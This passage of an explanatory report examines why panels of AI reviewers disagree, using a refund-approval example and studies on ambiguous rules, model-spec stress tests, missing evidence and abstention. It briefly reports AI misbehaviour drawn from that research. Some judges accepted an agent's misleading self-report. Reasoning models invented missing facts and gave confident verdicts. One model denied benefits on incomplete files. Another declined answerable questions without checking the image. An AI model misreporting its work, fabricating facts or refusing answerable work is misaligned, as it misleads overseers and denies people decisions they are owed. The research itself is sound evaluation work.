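The refund of €95 for an item plus €10 for shipping split the panel 3–2 because the rule requires approval above €100 without mentioning shipping. The operator adds "The limit includes shipping" and collects the five verdicts again. If all five now report a violation, the gap in the rule probably caused the split. The evidence is stronger if the operator also tries "The limit excludes shipping" and all five find no violation, because the verdicts then change with the wording. Neither sentence should affect the split over the €140 refund with an approval on record, since the amount is over the limit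 either way and two reviewers would still overlook the approval.

A split can also close by luck. Five reviewers that each vote at random are unanimous one time in 16, so the operator needs several runs under each wording. Verdicts on close cases can also change when the new wording clarifies nothing. Nakamura and colleagues gave seven models 64 versions of the same instructions, adding or leaving out parts such as the definition or a request to reason step by step. In the tasks where human coders were more consistent, GPT-OSS 20B's verdicts varied more across versions on texts the coders had split on (average Gini impurity 0.165) than on texts they had labelled unanimously (0.041). Five of the other six models showed the same pattern. The operator can therefore also rerun the panel with a paraphrase that leaves the gap in the instructions open. If the paraphrase closes the split too, there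 is no good evidence that the clarification was what closed it.

The rule may still be at fault if reviewers keep disagreeing after a sentence is added to clarify it. The new sentence may address the wrong gap, or the reviewers may not follow it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave models a ranking of 16 values that matched the models' own earlier answers, then had them choose between actions in moral dilemmas. Many models' choices fitted the ranking less well than they had without the instruction. An operator can check whether reviewers are following the new sentence by asking each one a question that it answers, such as whether €60 plus €50 for shipping is over the limit.

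Reviewers can also report a gap in the instructions if the answer format lets them. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference", the models did so in 48% to 100% of abstract comparisons between two values. In the dilemmas, some models almost never chose a side, while Llama models mostly did. The extra options reveal doubt that a yes-or-no format hides, but how often a model uses them partly reflects its habits.

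### An experiment with political texts

Nakamura and colleagues ran the clarify-and-rerun test on one task within a much larger study. They took 14 published political science studies that sort texts into categories, picked one concept from each, such as negative campaigning or fiscal policy, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen came from three leading journals. They added the fourteenth, on whether United Nations speeches present climate change as a security threat, because they expected models to struggle with the concept.

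Most of the studies hadn't published their coding instructions, so Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to draft a codebook from each article, then checked the codebook against the article. Thirteen models and three human coders applied the same codebooks to the same texts. The human coders were the authors themselves, all doctoral students trained in political science. They didn't discuss difficult cases, because the models wouldn't have had access to anything they settled by talking.

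The coders' agreement varied widely between tasks. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, which is no better than chance. The models also tended to agree more with the coders on tasks where the coders agreed more with each other. In the seven more reliable tasks, the coders' average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. In the other seven, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44.

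The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the coders. The gap in Gini impurity was almost as wide in the less reliable tasks (0.085 against 0.239) as in the more reliable ones (0.075 against 0.250). For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues gave five specialists the ten texts the models disagreed on least and the ten they disagreed on most. Pairs of specialists agreed 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, so expertise didn't remove the disagreement.

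They also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one task. The workers' Gini impurity rose from 0.24 on the texts where the models agreed most to 0.38 on those where they agreed least. But the workers were less reliable than the models. Their alpha with the three coders on these texts averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models.

When such different reviewers disagree on the same texts, random individual mistakes are unlikely to be the cause. But the overlap doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from the text or the codebook. Some texts might be hard to read. Nakamura and colleagues tested six features that might make them so, including length, rare words and negation. Only length predicted disagreement among the coders, and no feature clearly predicted it among the models. They suspect that disagreement depends on how a passage relates to the boundary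 of a category. One contested speech, for example, thanks a colleague in the conventional manner of the House of Commons. The codebook doesn't make clear whether such courtesies count as emotive rhetoric, which is the same kind of gap as the one about shipping.

To test the codebook directly, the researchers revised it for one task and had the coders and models label the same texts again. The task is to decide whether a passage of advice to American leaders during Cold War crises is mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. Alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64.

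Two weak models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, agreed with the coders less than before. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a clearer but more complex codebook may be harder for such models to apply. An operator with weak reviewers could therefore see disagreement grow after improving the rule and wrongly conclude that the old wording was fine.

### What one revised codebook can prove

The coders had seen all 100 texts before, and one of the three authors wrote the revision, so some of their improvement could come from familiarity with the texts or with their colleague's view of the concept. Neither explanation applies to the models, which start afresh on every run, or to the crowd workers, each of whom Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned to one task and one codebook. Ten workers used the original and 12 used the revision.

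| Measure | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the three coders (alpha) | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Disagreement among crowd workers (Gini impurity) | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among crowd workers (alpha) | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Crowd workers' raw agreement with the coders | 60% | 66% |

The fall in Gini impurity among crowd workers is statistically significant, but the rise in their agreement with the coders is not. Together with the models' results, this is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the disagreement on this task.

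It is less clear which part of the revision helped. Nakamura and colleagues describe clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. In the two versions they print, however, the definition and the rules are nearly identical, and the obvious difference is four worked examples, two military and two political. Examples can show where a boundary lies, but they can also give reviewers something to imitate without making the rule any clearer. In the experiment with 64 versions of the instructions, explicit rules raised agreement with the coders by about 3 percentage points, more than any other component but much less than the revised codebook did.

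One revision is also weak evidence about the other 13 tasks. This task had the third-lowest agreement of the 14, so it had more room to improve than most, while negative campaigning, with an alpha of 0.87, had almost none. A higher alpha over 100 texts also doesn't show why the coders split on any one of them. The coders still disagreed on some texts under the revised codebook, and that disagreement could have any cause.

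Rewriting the instructions can also create new disagreements. When Dsouza and Kovatchev changed the question format, total agreement stayed about the same, but the disagreements moved to other items. Before adopting a new wording, operators should therefore rerun both the cases on which the panel agreed and the disputed ones.

### How much of the doubt comes from the wording?

Rewriting a rule by hand for every disputed refund would take longer than deciding the refunds. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, introduced a method that automates the test. It has three steps:

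1. A language model writes several clarifications of the input, each of which settles on one possible reading.
2. The model under test answers the input several times with each clarification attached.
3. The operator compares the answers across readings.

The comparison uses the same formula as the ensembles in the previous section, with readings in place of models:

H(average answer) = average H(answer under each reading) + mutual information

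The mutual information now measures how much knowing the reading of the input helps to predict the answer. Hou and colleagues treat it as aleatoric uncertainty caused by ambiguous input. In an ensemble, where the models vary and the input stays fixed, it is usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty instead. The other term is the uncertainty that remains once the input is clear, which they attribute mainly to the model.

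In the shipping refund example, the limit can be read as including shipping or excluding it. Suppose a reviewer returns "breach" with probability 0.9 under the first reading and 0.1 under the second. If both readings are equally likely, the average probability is 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy under each reading is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the reading and the verdict is 0.53 bits. A little over half of the uncertainty therefore comes from the wording. The rest remains because the reviewer gives the unexpected verdict one time in ten even when the rule is clear.

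| "Breach" if the limit includes shipping | "Breach" if it excludes shipping | Total entropy | Average under each reading | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the second row, the reviewer's overall uncertainty is just as high, but clarifying the rule doesn't reduce it, so none of it comes from this gap in the rule. In the third row, the reviewer usually returns "breach" under both readings, so the rule's lack of guidance on shipping makes no difference to the case.

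The method can also find gaps that ordinary reruns miss. A reviewer that always counts shipping looks certain under the original rule, but its verdict changes once the operator tells it that the limit excludes shipping. A panel whose members all count shipping would change its verdict in the same way, so the method can detect an unclear rule even when the reviewers agree.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the mutual information could tell ambiguous inputs from clear ones. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, along with AmbigInst, a new dataset of ambiguous instructions they generated with ChatGPT. AmbigInst is closer to the problem of an unclear rule. The table gives GPT-3.5's AUROC scores, where 0.5 again means guessing.

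| Signal | Ambiguous questions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's answers | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Mutual information, clarifications written by a model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mutual information, the dataset's own clarifications | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The method clearly beat the entropy of the answers. The difference between the last two rows shows where it tends to fail. It worked very well when given the right readings, but the model that wrote the clarifications often missed them. Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after consulting Wikipedia, whereas Hou and colleagues made those in AmbigInst explicit. The mutual information can be 0 for a badly worded rule if no clarification mentions the gap that matters. A refund policy, for example, may contain gaps that only someone who knows the business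 would think of.

In a later study, the classifier that Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained to recognise ambiguous questions did about as well on AmbigQA as the clarification method did with model-generated clarifications. The two studies used different models and samples, so this rough comparison doesn't establish which is better. A classifier takes less compute to run, but it returns only a probability, whereas the clarifications show the person responsible for the rule which reading changes the verdict.

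The score also depends on how often each reading appears. If nine of ten clarifications include shipping and one excludes it, the mutual information in the refund example drops from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, although the rule is no clearer. An operator can avoid this by merging clarifications that express the same reading and deciding separately how much weight each reading deserves.

A clarification can also add a fact to the case when it should only explain the rule. Hou and colleagues' main example clarifies the question "Who is the president of this country?" by specifying the United States, which supplies missing information. Applied carelessly to the refund with the broken transcript, the same method would generate the clarifications "a manager approved this" and "no manager approved this". The verdict depends on which is true, so the disagreement would be attributed to the wording when the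 cause is missing evidence. Hou and colleagues do allow for clarifying the instructions and the question separately. For a reviewer, that means rewording only the rule and leaving the case file unchanged.

The method also assumes that unclear input is the only source of real variation in the correct answers. The diabetes question from Tomov and colleagues violates this assumption, because several medications remain valid however clearly one words the question. The method would count the remaining spread in answers as the model's own uncertainty. It also requires many verdicts. With four readings, ten runs per reading and five reviewers, a single refund takes 200.

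### Disagreement over long specifications

AI companies' specifications for how their models should behave are much longer than a refund rule, which may be only a few sentences, and their gaps are harder to find by reading. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement among models to look for gaps in OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed public specification at the time.

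They drew random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write user requests that force a trade-off between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises 50% savings from moving to the cloud, with no caveats. Including variants that lean towards one value or the other, they produced more than 410,000 scenarios and collected responses from 12 models.

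For each request and each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (the response strongly opposes the value) to 6 (the response strongly favours it), and every response was scored using that scale as the rubric. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values gives the larger result. Scores of 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1 from five models give a standard deviation of about 2.4, while scores of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 give about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high.

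Next, three AI judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole specification and decided whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. They could answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous", and a response failed if most of them chose "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Zhang and colleagues were especially interested in scenarios where all five models failed, because if five very different responses all break the specification, there may be no response that satisfies it. All five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

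Some of these scenarios exposed principles that contradict each other, which raises questions of value as well as wording. Others exposed vague terms. For example, two models gave different advice on charging lower prices in poorer regions, one stressing fairness and the other the market, and the judges found that neither had kept to an "objective point of view". The specification doesn't make clear what an objective view of such a question would be.

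The judges often disagreed with each other too. Over 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%, an average of 72%. Since the judges failed 40% of responses on average, they would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% by chance. Fleiss' kappa is therefore about 0.20/0.48 = 0.42, which is only moderate.

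Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of these splits came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversight. In one example, a parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the model supplies one. The o3 judge passed the response because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The specification calls for factual accuracy but doesn't settle whether omissions count as inaccuracies.

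In another example, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal as reasonable pushback in the user's own interest. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that the specification lets users have their own texts transformed.

These examples are persuasive, but models can write a plausible justification for almost any verdict. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in strictness, since Claude failed many more responses than the other two. The study compares scenarios under a single fixed specification, so it shows that disagreement and problems with the rules occur together but doesn't show that the wording causes the disagreement. The clarify-and-rerun test could settle individual cases. If adding a sentence on omissions made the judges agree about the curriculum, Zhang and colleagues'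 explanation of that split would be right. The scenarios are also deliberately difficult, so disputes over interpretation are probably rarer in ordinary use.

Agreement among models doesn't show that a specification is clear. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this broke the specification, which says that no topic is off limits and that models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. It includes an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. One could defend the refusals by pointing out that the specification also demands accuracy. Because the models all behaved the same way, a search for disagreement would never have found the conflict.

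Varied responses are not always a reason to rewrite a rule, because a rule can leave room for several acceptable responses on purpose. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed all the responses.

### Methods from the law

Legislatures and agencies rewrite ambiguous rules, and courts interpret them using standard principles called canons. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts both approaches for AI judges.

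Five open-weight models judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each of an initial 56 rules based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one did so in over 85% of them.

They then wrote 12 prompts, each telling a judge how to interpret the rule. One is narrow, like textualism, which interprets a law by its words, and another is broad, like purposivism, which interprets a law by its purpose. The other ten come from more specific canons of interpretation. For the five most disputed rules, they extended the test to 5,000 conversations, including the first 1,000, and compared how much the judges disagreed with each prompt and without such guidance. Disagreement was at or near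 its highest without guidance for all five rules. How much the prompts helped depended on the rule. Many improved agreement on a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

The prompts could also serve as a diagnostic. If a panel finds a breach under the broad prompt and none under the narrow one, the verdict depends on how one reads the rule. This test avoids the weak step in the clarification method, which is guessing the specific gap in advance, but it doesn't show which words need changing. By default, all five models tended towards broad readings, though most read a few rules narrowly, so an unguided panel can agree simply because its members lean the same way.

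The second approach rewrites the rule in a loop. He and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B judge each response under all 12 prompts, as a stand-in for 12 reasonable interpreters. A smaller model saw three conversations on which these interpreters disagreed and proposed ten revisions of the rule. The loop kept the revision with the lowest average entropy on a set of difficult conversations and repeated the process from there, stopping after ten rounds or once the improvement became negligible. In a second version, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement and penalizing revisions that strayed far from the original text.

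The table shows the best revisions that most of the human annotators did not think substantially changed the meaning. He and colleagues measured entropy on 5,000 conversations that they had not used for the rewriting.

| The response must ... | Change in wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" became "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
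| Respect privacy, family and property | "respect" became "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | "respect" became "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

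The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, which probably explains much of their effect. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A strict interpreter could say that a pasta recipe fails to "discourage and oppose" it, while a generous one could say that the rule doesn't apply. Under the new wording, the recipe complies. This makes the rule clearer but also weaker, since a response that describes torture without comment may now pass.

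All 12 interpreters in this experiment were the same model with different prompts, so the improvement may not fully carry over to a panel of different models. Entropy also measures only whether the interpreters agree, so it would drop just as much if they all began failing every response as if they all began passing every response.

### Buying agreement at the price of validity

One objection to these results is that anyone can make reviewers agree by making the rule mechanical enough, but the rule may then no longer measure what it should. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of counting a keyword, which any two coders can do identically but which usually misses the concept. If a company required approval for every refund to a customer who mentions shipping, the panel would stop arguing about shipping, but managers would have to approve €5 refunds. Aroyo and Welty's annotators had a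 rule of this kind, which required them to treat Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington while she was leaving it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their loop improves consistency without guaranteeing that the rule still reflects its author's intent.

The objection matters less for diagnosis, because an operator can try both sentences about shipping without adopting either. If the verdict changes with the reading, the rule has a gap, and the operator can ask its author which reading was intended. Software can find the two readings, but agreement among reviewers is no reason to prefer one of them.

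If the company wants to keep the new wording, validity matters too, and it can test this separately. Nakamura and colleagues compared their labels for the Cold War texts with the original researchers' labels. Under the revised codebook, the three coders disagreed with the original labels about as often as they disagreed with each other. If they had only settled on a convention of their own, their labels should have moved away from the original ones. The four added examples came from the original study, which may have helped the coders match its labels. The original labels can contain mistakes too, but an independent reference can reveal a drift in meaning. A company could ask the head of customer policy to decide 50 refunds without seeing the new rule, and then check whether the panel's verdicts under that rule match those decisions.

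Nakamura and colleagues recommend revising a codebook until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements, then treating any texts still in dispute as ambiguous. Even with a more detailed codebook for the climate speeches, they judged 24 of 200 passages ambiguous. Forcing such passages into one category would raise agreement without making the labels more valid.

They propose reporting a range instead. The lower bound counts every ambiguous case as negative, and the upper bound counts them all as positive. If 20 of 100 refunds are clear breaches and 12 are ambiguous, the breach rate is between 20% and 32%. An auditor can then report honestly on the whole batch, but the company still has to decide each of the 12 ambiguous refunds.

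## How can one tell that evidence is missing?

No rewording of the approval rule would settle the €140 refund in case (b), because the amount is over the limit however the rule is read, and the broken transcript doesn't show whether a manager approved it.

The test is like the one for unclear rules, except that the operator changes the case file instead of the rule. The operator writes two versions of the missing lines, one in which a manager approves the refund and one in which the agent issues it without asking, and reruns the panel on both. If all five reviewers pass the first version and report a violation in the second, the missing lines caused the split. If some still report a violation in the first version, they are probably overlooking the approval, as in case (d).

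A company can choose whether its limit includes shipping, but whether a manager approved a refund is a matter of fact. The invented lines therefore show only that the fact matters, and someone still has to get the real ones. Once the rest of the transcript arrives, the verdict depends only on whether it contains an approval.

The operator can also run the test in reverse by deleting the approval from a complete file. If the reviewer's verdict stays the same, it wasn't relying on the approval. Mohammadi's support desk shows why it matters to compare matched files. The reviewer that saw only the request and the reply flagged faultless runs just as often as matching runs with faults that left the reply unchanged, so it hadn't detected those faults. Without that comparison, its flag rates of 34% to 76% on the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, could be mistaken for partial success.

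### Four kinds of missing evidence

| Situation | Refund example | Change before the rerun | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the fact | The manager approved by phone | Add each possible fact in turn | Ask the manager |
| The fact exists, but nobody retrieved it | The approval is in a log outside the case file | Add the log entry | Fetch it automatically |
| Reviewers saw different material | Three saw the transcript, two saw the log | Swap the files | Share or combine the material |
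| Sources conflict | The transcript shows an approval, the log shows none | Remove one source at a time | Find out which source is right |

A reviewer may report that evidence is missing when it isn't. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from storage to verdict. In small collections where searching was easy, their system labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when the correct label was a firm verdict. For 33 of these, the complete evidence had reached the model. The model abstained on 15 of the 33, and on the other 18 the system's automatic checks overturned its firm verdict.

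More searching can't correct such errors. Letting the model search several times took two to nine times as many model calls and didn't consistently improve accuracy. When the same model had to search full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and repeated searching didn't recover the loss. These figures come from one small model, so they may differ for other models. Still, it makes sense to check whether the fact is already in the file before searching for more evidence.

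Reviewers can disagree because they saw different material, even if they would judge the same material the same way. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave one model the same definition of harm and varied only what it could inspect after an agent had finished a task. One version read the record of the agent's actions, and the other could query the files and systems the agent had changed. The two versions disagreed on about a third of the 127 real harms. Only the second caught 33 and only the first caught 10, while both caught 66 and neither caught 18. An operator can test for this cause by swapping the material each reviewer sees. If the verdicts swap too, the difference in material caused the disagreement.

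Giving every reviewer all the evidence is not always the best remedy. A version with access to both sources made about half as many checks as the one that inspected only the systems, and it missed more harms. Some material can also mislead reviewers. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), three open-weight models judged video clips after reading the video-making agent's own account of its work, and they accepted 78% to 90% of clips in which the requested event was visibly missing. The strongest commercial models didn't make this mistake. Similarly, the log is better evidence of whether a refund was approved than the refund agent's note that it "obtained approval."

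Conflicting evidence needs a different response from missing evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four recent models on 150 real-world claims whose evidence pointed both ways. The models could answer "conflicting", and the prompt described that label in detail with three examples, but they still picked a side on 21% to 48% of the claims. When Xu asked two of the models separately whether the evidence was mixed, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side, so it is worth asking that question separately. Xu argues that retrieving more evidence can't help, because nothing is missing. That is true when a benchmark fixes the evidence, but if a transcript and a log contradict each other, the manager's own email might show which is wrong.

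### Which missing fact would change the verdict?

Every case file lacks countless facts, and most of them don't matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure how much a fact matters by its regret, the loss that even the safest decision risks while the fact is unknown:

regret = min over decisions of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

A verdict has a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. On the €140 refund, "violation" is wrong if a manager approved it, and "no violation" is wrong if none did. Either verdict risks a loss of 1, so the regret is 1. On a €60 refund, "no violation" is right whether or not a manager approved it, so the regret is 0 and nobody needs the missing lines.

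A fact can also matter only in combination with others. In one of Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, a limit on the length of rides had a regret of 0 on its own but 0.141 once the other hidden facts were known. Similarly, whether a manager was authorized to approve refunds matters only once an approval turns up. The operator therefore has to repeat the test after each new fact.

*CLAIM* (2026) instead has several models answer a request before and after a simulated clarification, then picks the question that most reduces the entropy of their answers. For the 3–2 refund, the contents of the approval log could reduce the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0, while the customer's reason for returning the item would leave it unchanged. But if all five reviewers had assumed that nobody approved the refund, the entropy would already be 0 and no question could reduce it. Comparing the verdicts with and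 without an approval would still show that the panel's verdict depends on a fact nobody has checked.

Models have often been poor at finding the right question to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives models problems that each lack at most one necessary fact and has them pick the question from a list. It separates ambiguity, where each reading has an answer, from underspecification, where no answer is possible without more information. Refund cases (a) and (b) differ in the same way.

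| Share of correct questions | o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 50% | 37% | 27% | 30% |
| Planning | 42% | 47% | 24% | 8% |
| School maths, in words | 91% | 85% | 87% | 91% |
| School maths, as equations | 98% | 97% | 97% | 95% |

When Li and colleagues kept only the logic problems that a model could solve with all the facts, its low score for picking the right question hardly changed, so an inability to do logic doesn't explain the low scores. A simple search program found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems. If a refund rule can be written as a list of formal conditions, ordinary software may therefore identify the missing fact more reliably than a language model.

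These models are old, and later benchmarks are harder. *MIRA-Math* (2026) makes the model request the exact missing value in its own words, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) has it ask over several turns and stop once it knows enough. Tang and colleagues tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated operator held facts missing from the records. They paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't. The models were only slightly better at uncovering the facts that mattered, finding 39% to 52% of them and 32% to 41% of the others. The models' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they received all the facts at the start.

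### Checking the file before giving a verdict

An operator can ask whether the file is sufficient before asking for a verdict. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it works on new cases. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test items. The definition also treats contradictory texts as insufficient, so the check alone can't distinguish a broken transcript from two conflicting records.

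A model can answer correctly even when the file is insufficient. Joren and colleagues' models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes from knowledge acquired in training and sometimes by luck, which is more likely when the answer is yes or no. Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence improved accuracy by up to 10% on the questions the model answered. For refunds, though, the evidence still doesn't support a lucky verdict, and it can be hard to tell from reviewers' past accuracy how often they are guessing.

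The closest test to the refund case comes from unemployment benefits. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department and wrote 250 questions based on state law and training materials. For 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four facts needed for a decision, so the right answer was "inconclusive".

| System | Correct on complete cases | Correct on incomplete cases |
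|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, told to defer if facts are missing | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an evidence checklist | 89% | 89% |

The standard prompt asked for a "clear determination", which probably encouraged premature verdicts. Telling GPT 5.2 to defer prevented most of them, but it also withheld decisions on many complete cases.

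The checklist method did well on both. The first step extracts the facts that the law and guidance require. The second looks for each fact in the case and marks it as satisfied, with a quotation, or as unaddressed. The third reviews these marks and allows a verdict only if no critical gap remains. Merging the three steps into one reduced accuracy on incomplete cases from 89% to 75%. The method also forbids inferring from silence that something didn't happen, as three reviewers did in case (b). For that refund, the checklist would mark the amount as satisfied and the approval as unaddressed, so the operator would know to fetch evidence about the approval. However, Afane and colleagues created the gaps by deleting facts, whereas real files are often vague or contradictory.

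### When reviewers agree on a guess

When a necessary fact is missing, models may all guess the same way, leaving no disagreement to investigate. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that don't allow a definite answer. Some were maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often invented the missing details, and gave definite answers even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A prompt that described when to abstain helped.

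Newer models do better when "insufficient evidence" is one of the allowed answers. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite imagery, always allowed it. Ten models each chose it in at least 30 of 36 runs on questions where it was correct, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. Some models now abstain too readily. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer in 39% of runs on one group of answerable questions, mostly without looking at an image.

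Models still have trouble with longer investigations. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the cause of accidents and failures in 84% of cases, but also named a cause in 17 of 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined.

The benefits study shows how reviewers can agree by making the same guess. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. A panel of models with this tendency would often deny a claim unanimously. When instructed to defer, GPT 5.2 was correct on 90% of incomplete cases with a single answer, 58% with the consensus of several answers, and 49% with a debate between copies of the model.

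If the case file doesn't mention an approval and all five refund reviewers take that to mean there was none, they vote 5–0, and a system that escalates only split votes never sends the case to a human. The operator can catch this by rerunning the reviewers with the facts the rule depends on added or removed, even when the vote is unanimous. The refund rule depends on only two facts, the amount and the approval, so the test needs few reruns.

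### Detecting gaps in medical questions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, looked inside the model for signs that information was missing before it answered. They took clear questions from three medical datasets and had GPT-4o make them ambiguous by omitting clinical details, using vaguer descriptions or adding mild contradictions. For example, a question about how to treat an itchy rash is hard to answer safely without knowing when the rash appeared or what the patient had used on it.

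The researchers recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, at the end of each question. A simple classifier multiplied each activation by a learned weight, added the results and converted the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 triggered a request for clarification. On four open models, the classifier distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to nearly 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy.

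Replacing each flagged question with its clear original, to simulate clarification, raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on average, with gains between 4.8 and 17.5 points depending on the model and dataset. These gains are close to a best case, because real patients may not know or mention the missing details. All the questions in this part of the study were ambiguous, so the result doesn't account for the burden of needless requests for clarification.

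The detection scores may also be too high. GPT-4o wrote all the ambiguous questions and none of the clear ones, so the classifier could have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. The classifier also gives one score for omissions, vague wording and contradictions together, so an operator can't tell from a high score whether to fetch a fact, reword the question or compare sources. The method works only on models whose activations the operator can read.

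### Fetch the fact or ask a person?

Some reviewers can look for missing evidence themselves, which *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends when the supplied text isn't enough to decide the verdict. Suppose a lookup costs f, a human review costs h, and the lookup settles the case with probability p. Looking first and asking a human only if the lookup doesn't settle the case costs f + (1 − p)h on average. If f is less than p × h, this is cheaper than going straight to a human.

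In Setia and colleagues' tests, the reviewer that inspected the agent's systems cost about $0.51 per case with GPT-4.1 and $0.04 with a DeepSeek model. If a human review cost $4, inspection would break even if it settled 13% of cases with GPT-4.1, or 1% with DeepSeek. Querying one approval log should cost far less. These figures hold only if the lookup returns the right record, since a wrong one could settle the case incorrectly.

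Only a person can supply a fact that was never recorded, such as an approval by phone, or correct an outdated record. The question should go to the manager concerned and be specific, such as "Did you approve this €140 refund before the agent issued it?" In Tang and colleagues' study, 19 people played the operator who knew the missing facts. After the model proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

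Sometimes nobody can find out whether the manager gave approval, because the log is gone and the manager doesn't remember. The company then needs a rule about the burden of proof, for example that an approval without a record doesn't count. Under that rule, a search that finds no record is enough to report a violation.

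## How can one tell that the reviewers weigh values differently?

In case (c), the panel split 3–2 on the bereaved customer's late refund, where the rule's two aims, compassion and equal treatment, conflict. To find out whether the reviewers weigh these aims differently, the operator can ask each one for an overall verdict and, separately, for answers to narrower questions, such as whether the refund was compassionate and whether it treated customers equally. If the reviewers agree on the narrower questions but not on the verdict, they probably weigh the aims differently. If they disagree on a narrower question, the operator should look there first, because one of them may have misread the file.

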